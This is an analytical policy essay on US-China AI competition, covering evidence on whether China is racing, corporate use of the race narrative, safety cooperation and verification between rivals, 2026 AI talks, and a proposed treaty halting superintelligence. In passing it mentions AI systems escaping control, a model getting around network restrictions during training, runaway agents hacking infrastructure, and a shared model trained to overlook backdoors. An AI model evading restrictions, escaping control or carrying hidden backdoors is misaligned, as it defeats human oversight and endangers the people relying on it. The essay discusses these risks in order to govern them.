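Chinese spending looks small for a race. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, offers another explanation for the difference, which is that China has far fewer chips. He cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said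 that a shortage of chips holds them back. They might spend far more if they could buy the chips they wanted.

This is a good objection to arguments that rely on spending alone. But the Chinese government has reportedly discouraged companies from importing Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to create demand for Huawei's. A government that expected a race for survival to end within a few years would take every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to be planning for its chip industry over a decade or more.

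People who believe China is racing often point to smuggling and theft. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a House hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", at which the committee's chairman called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat". In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. These cases support Aschenbrenner's warnings about security, but they are weak evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, because a company that only wanted to sell a better chatbot would want the same chips and secrets.

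Chinese denials don't settle the matter either. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and advises its State Council, called the race "an inaccurate narrative" at a panel in the US Capitol in April 2026. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group that objected to the panel, stresses his ties to the government. A Chinese official would say this whether or not China was racing, so his statement is weak evidence.

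How China treats its technology is more informative. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and Chinese companies still give away some of their best models. A country that hoped to win a race with those models would be unlikely to let them be published. A secret program might also exist, but it would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and the companies would notice.

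In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers, including job losses, cyberattacks and political instability, more seriously than Washington does. But he expects China to refuse to slow down in response to a danger that American companies are creating. So even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it may not help others avoid it.

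In 2026, reviewers of the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* reached mixed conclusions about China. Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, as Aschenbrenner expected. His clearest mistake was predicting that openly released models would fall behind while secret algorithms protected the American lead. Some reviewers saw smuggling and espionage as signs of the contest he had predicted, but others saw little sign that the Chinese state was paying for the enormous training runs his argument requires.

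On this evidence, some Chinese companies want AGI and the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, but the case that the state is trying to reach superintelligence before America is weak. That might change quickly, since much of what a country needs for ordinary AI would also be useful in a race. For now, Aschenbrenner's warning looks more like the low-q case, in which a warning has to do a lot of good to outweigh its harm.

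### How American companies used the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, investigates why the race story became popular in Washington despite such thin evidence. Lu presents much of their research in Transformer, using public material such as newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, as well as government contract records and earlier reporting.

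Lu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. Technology companies soon found the fear useful. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors".

Defense companies used the same argument to sell AI to the military. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year Wang co-wrote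 *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a race to superintelligence.

Some people who spread the story worried more about catastrophe than about sales. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was one of several officials behind the chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organizations that influenced the Biden administration. So the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of losing to China reached Washington partly through the same people, well before Aschenbrenner combined them in his essays.

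Other researchers have found the same pattern. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* notes that by 2019 the institute had identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as the story's loudest supporters. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" in which American companies appear as builders of technology that carries American values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all mentioned foreign competition when they advised the government on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

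Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat.

This is good evidence that companies use the race story when it helps them, but weaker evidence that the story changed policy. Lu gives examples but does not measure how often companies made other arguments. The Pentagon's budget requests also rose while AI was becoming far more capable, so it might have bought more AI anyway.

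A company can have a selfish reason to say something true. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race story largely "a fiction" that people promote almost only in the West, but a study of American lobbying can't establish what Chinese leaders want. The researchers have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, as Lu discloses.

People have also drawn different conclusions from the race story. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a conference where Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips needed controls but wanted to spread other American technology around the world. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulation.

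Companies that use the race story to avoid regulation may end up regulated anyway. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that once a government sees AI as a matter of national security, it has a reason to review and license American models as well as to keep Chinese ones out. A licensing office could require evidence of alignment before a company released a model, or it could care only about keeping the model away from China.

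## Whether rivals can work on alignment together

Cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China can mean anything from setting up a hotline to halting AI development, and some of it already happens. But supporters of a race usually assume that the two countries can't cooperate. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful, and the national security professionals whom Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed didn't take cooperation seriously.

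### Why a country might help its rival

If a superintelligence that escaped control in either the United States or China would harm people in both, each country gains when the other's systems are aligned.

Suppose that each country is equally likely to build superintelligence first, and that an American system has an 80% chance of staying under control and a Chinese one 60%. Suppose also that Americans score a controlled American system at 1, a loss of control at 0, and a controlled Chinese system at 0.5 because they would dislike it but survive. The expected score for the United States is then 0.55. If it gives China a method that raises the Chinese figure to 80%, its expected score rises to 0.60. Sharing the method benefits the United States unless it also speeds China up enough to raise its chance of finishing first above 62.5%. An American who thought a controlled Chinese system was as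 bad as a loss of control would gain nothing by sharing.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

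Alignment methods are harder to share than bomb locks because many of them make an AI system more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that also made language models much better at doing what customers asked. Armies would benefit too, since a commander won't rely on drones that sometimes ignore orders, and a method that makes them obey removes a good reason not to use them. A government that shares such a method makes an accident less likely but may also help to arm its rival.

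### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any proposed cooperation on AI safety:

1. Would it make the world's most capable AI systems more capable?
2. Would it help the rival more than the country that shares?
3. Would it reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
4. Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor?

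They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data center's security, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance | May be well suited |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments push for standards that favor their own companies | May be well suited |
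| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | One side tampers with the cluster or uses it to build something dangerous | More challenging |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Testers reveal how to get the best performance out of a model, or what they know about cyberattacks | More challenging |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms claims that a country has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The two sides could develop the verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws, to guard against a hidden way of faking compliance.

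Evaluation is riskier because a good tester tries to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A tester who shared a similar trick with a rival today would help that rival get more out of its own models. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues don't advise governments to avoid the two harder areas, and they think rivals could safely work together on some evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers.

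These verdicts seem sensible, but they come from reasoning about each area rather than from a record of what went wrong in past projects. Bucknall and colleagues also didn't try to measure the benefits. That omission matters here because cooperation in the two easier areas wouldn't itself align an AI system. Two countries could agree on how to count chips and define an incident while each built a system it couldn't control.

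The four questions also apply to alignment methods such as scalable oversight, in which a second model might help a person check a program. A model that finds deliberate backdoors will also find ordinary bugs, so developers everywhere could use it to train better programming systems. If the American version is better, China gains more from an exchange, and its army could use the model to look for flaws in American software. A general description of the method gives away few other secrets, but the training examples might include real flaws that nobody has fixed. If China supplied a finished model, its makers might have trained it to overlook one kind of backdoor.

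On these criteria, neither government should hand over the finished model or accept one. They could more safely share a test, such as a thousand harmless programs with planted faults, and report how many faults a person catches with and without help. Each side would learn whether the other's approach worked and could then build its own version. The exchange would still carry some risk, because the test would also give developers a score to aim for. Sharing a test would also do less for safety than sharing the method, which is what would make the rival's systems easier to control.

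Much alignment research already passes between the United States and China. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on AI safety papers with American authors, although most of those papers have no foreign author. When a company publishes an alignment method, it becomes available to rivals without any agreement. Governments would have to decide whether to share the methods that companies now keep secret, and there may be more secret methods if a government takes over AI development.

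### What the talks commit anyone to

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, who publish joint statements. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, they named verification as an area for joint work. The participants speak only for themselves, so the statements don't bind any government or company. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, so his paper isn't an entirely independent endorsement of them.

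Official contacts started later. An American and a Chinese president first discussed AI in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's summary of the meeting doesn't go that far. The leaders' statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't restrict how either country develops AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect a limit on automating nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand", and automation might appeal to a weaker country that was losing ground.

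Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This self-interest may keep Washington attending, but it also gives the Chinese delegates a reason to say very little.

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including runaway agents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

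Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits". The two countries haven't said publicly what counts as an incident or who will receive the reports. It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have to report a model that got around its network restrictions during training.

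The channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, and Beijing would need some reason to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would do this. But the channel deals with a loss of control only after it has happened.

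The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Still, Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest they have come to working on alignment. It falls partly under protocols and partly under evaluation, so officials could begin with how a company should organize its tests and leave out the most revealing techniques.

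Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain "always" under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

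The military promise goes beyond the one on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the promise doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. Nobody has defined what counts as a major operation. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

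The governments scheduled another round of dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This arrangement has kept the subject on senior officials' agenda, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing called "economic coercion". The presidents still met, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

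China and the United States can cooperate on some AI safety work, but everything they have done so far suggests they won't accept limits on what they build. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump is willing to talk because the president believes America is ahead, as Bessent suggested in May. If he and Bessent are right, the lead makes talks easier to start, but Trump has also treated it as a reason not to slow down.

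### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what a treaty with real limits might contain. They presented the proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They don't think researchers will solve alignment before companies build superintelligence, so they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops its development, possibly for decades.

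The main limit applies to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the training
- below 10²², developers need no permission.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations to train, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

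To check compliance, governments would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to data centers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, 16 hidden chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

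Like Aguirre's cap, these limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Within about five years, a developer could therefore match a model that is now above the upper limit without needing to ask permission. For this reason, the agreement also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

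Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would have drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, investors would lose a lot of money, and inspections might expose secrets. A government could abuse its power to monitor computers and researchers, though Scher and colleagues consider it more dangerous to let perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence.

The United States would also give up its technological lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei see the lead as the source of time for alignment, but under the agreement the halt would give everyone that time. Losing an American lead of seven months is a small sacrifice for ten years of research. The loss would matter more if the agreement collapsed, because the two countries might then start racing again from about the same position, and neither would have a lead that gave it time to be cautious.

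The agreement wouldn't guarantee that anyone used the time well. It would end once alignment researchers had many years of success and broadly agreed on their methods. But they would have to develop those methods on existing models and small new ones, and Amodei argues that researchers learn more from capable models. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can safely learn from a system that might escape. They admit that a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot, so people more hopeful about alignment could support a shorter agreement.

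Because neither government is willing to sign, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. The incident channel could be a first step, though neither government has presented it as one.

### The breakout objection

Aschenbrenner objects that a country could break out of any such treaty, resume work and win within months. A country might do this in secret or in the open.

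The proposed inspections are a fairly good safeguard against large-scale secret training. A project with 100,000 chips needs a great deal of power and equipment, and inspectors would already be in the known data centers. Finding unknown data centers is harder. The $2.5 billion worth of servers in the American smuggling case would amount to tens of thousands of chips at H100 prices, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 could pass the upper limit in about three days. Passing the limit doesn't produce a superintelligence, but this possibility shows why Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones.

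Secret research is the bigger gap. A team of forty people with a new idea wouldn't need a building visible to satellites, and it could test much of its work below the lower threshold. A government that hid such a team for three years might need far fewer chips once it began working openly. Whistleblowers would help more in a country where they could expect a fair trial.

In an open breakout, a government expels the inspectors and uses its own chips, and the other side would know the same day. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips makes this kind of breakout faster, and that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and the factories. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. It relies on governments to respond firmly to a breakout, first with sanctions and then with stronger measures to disrupt the project.

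Keeping the chips also weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with complete nuclear disarmament, because the other countries would still have data centers and engineers. If China expelled the inspectors and the United States needed a month to restart its program, China would have a head start of about a month, plus whatever it had learned in secret. That lead might be decisive during an intelligence explosion, but is unlikely to be if superintelligence is still several years of work away.

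The strength of this objection therefore depends on when the halt begins. It is weak if countries stop while their best models still need a lot of human help, because a cheater would have a long way to go. Once companies have systems that can do AI research by themselves, the objection becomes strong, since a cheater could start an intelligence explosion with an existing model. Preventing that would mean monitoring how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive inspections. OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern suggests that the objection is already stronger than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2025.

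It also applies to the deal Aschenbrenner would offer other countries, because his coalition would have to find hidden chips and secret research teams. The coalition would have a superintelligence to help enforce the deal, which is an advantage if the United States can control it. Scher and colleagues' plan would rely on governments that had agreed to stop while they still feared each other, and those governments would need to respond to a violation within weeks.
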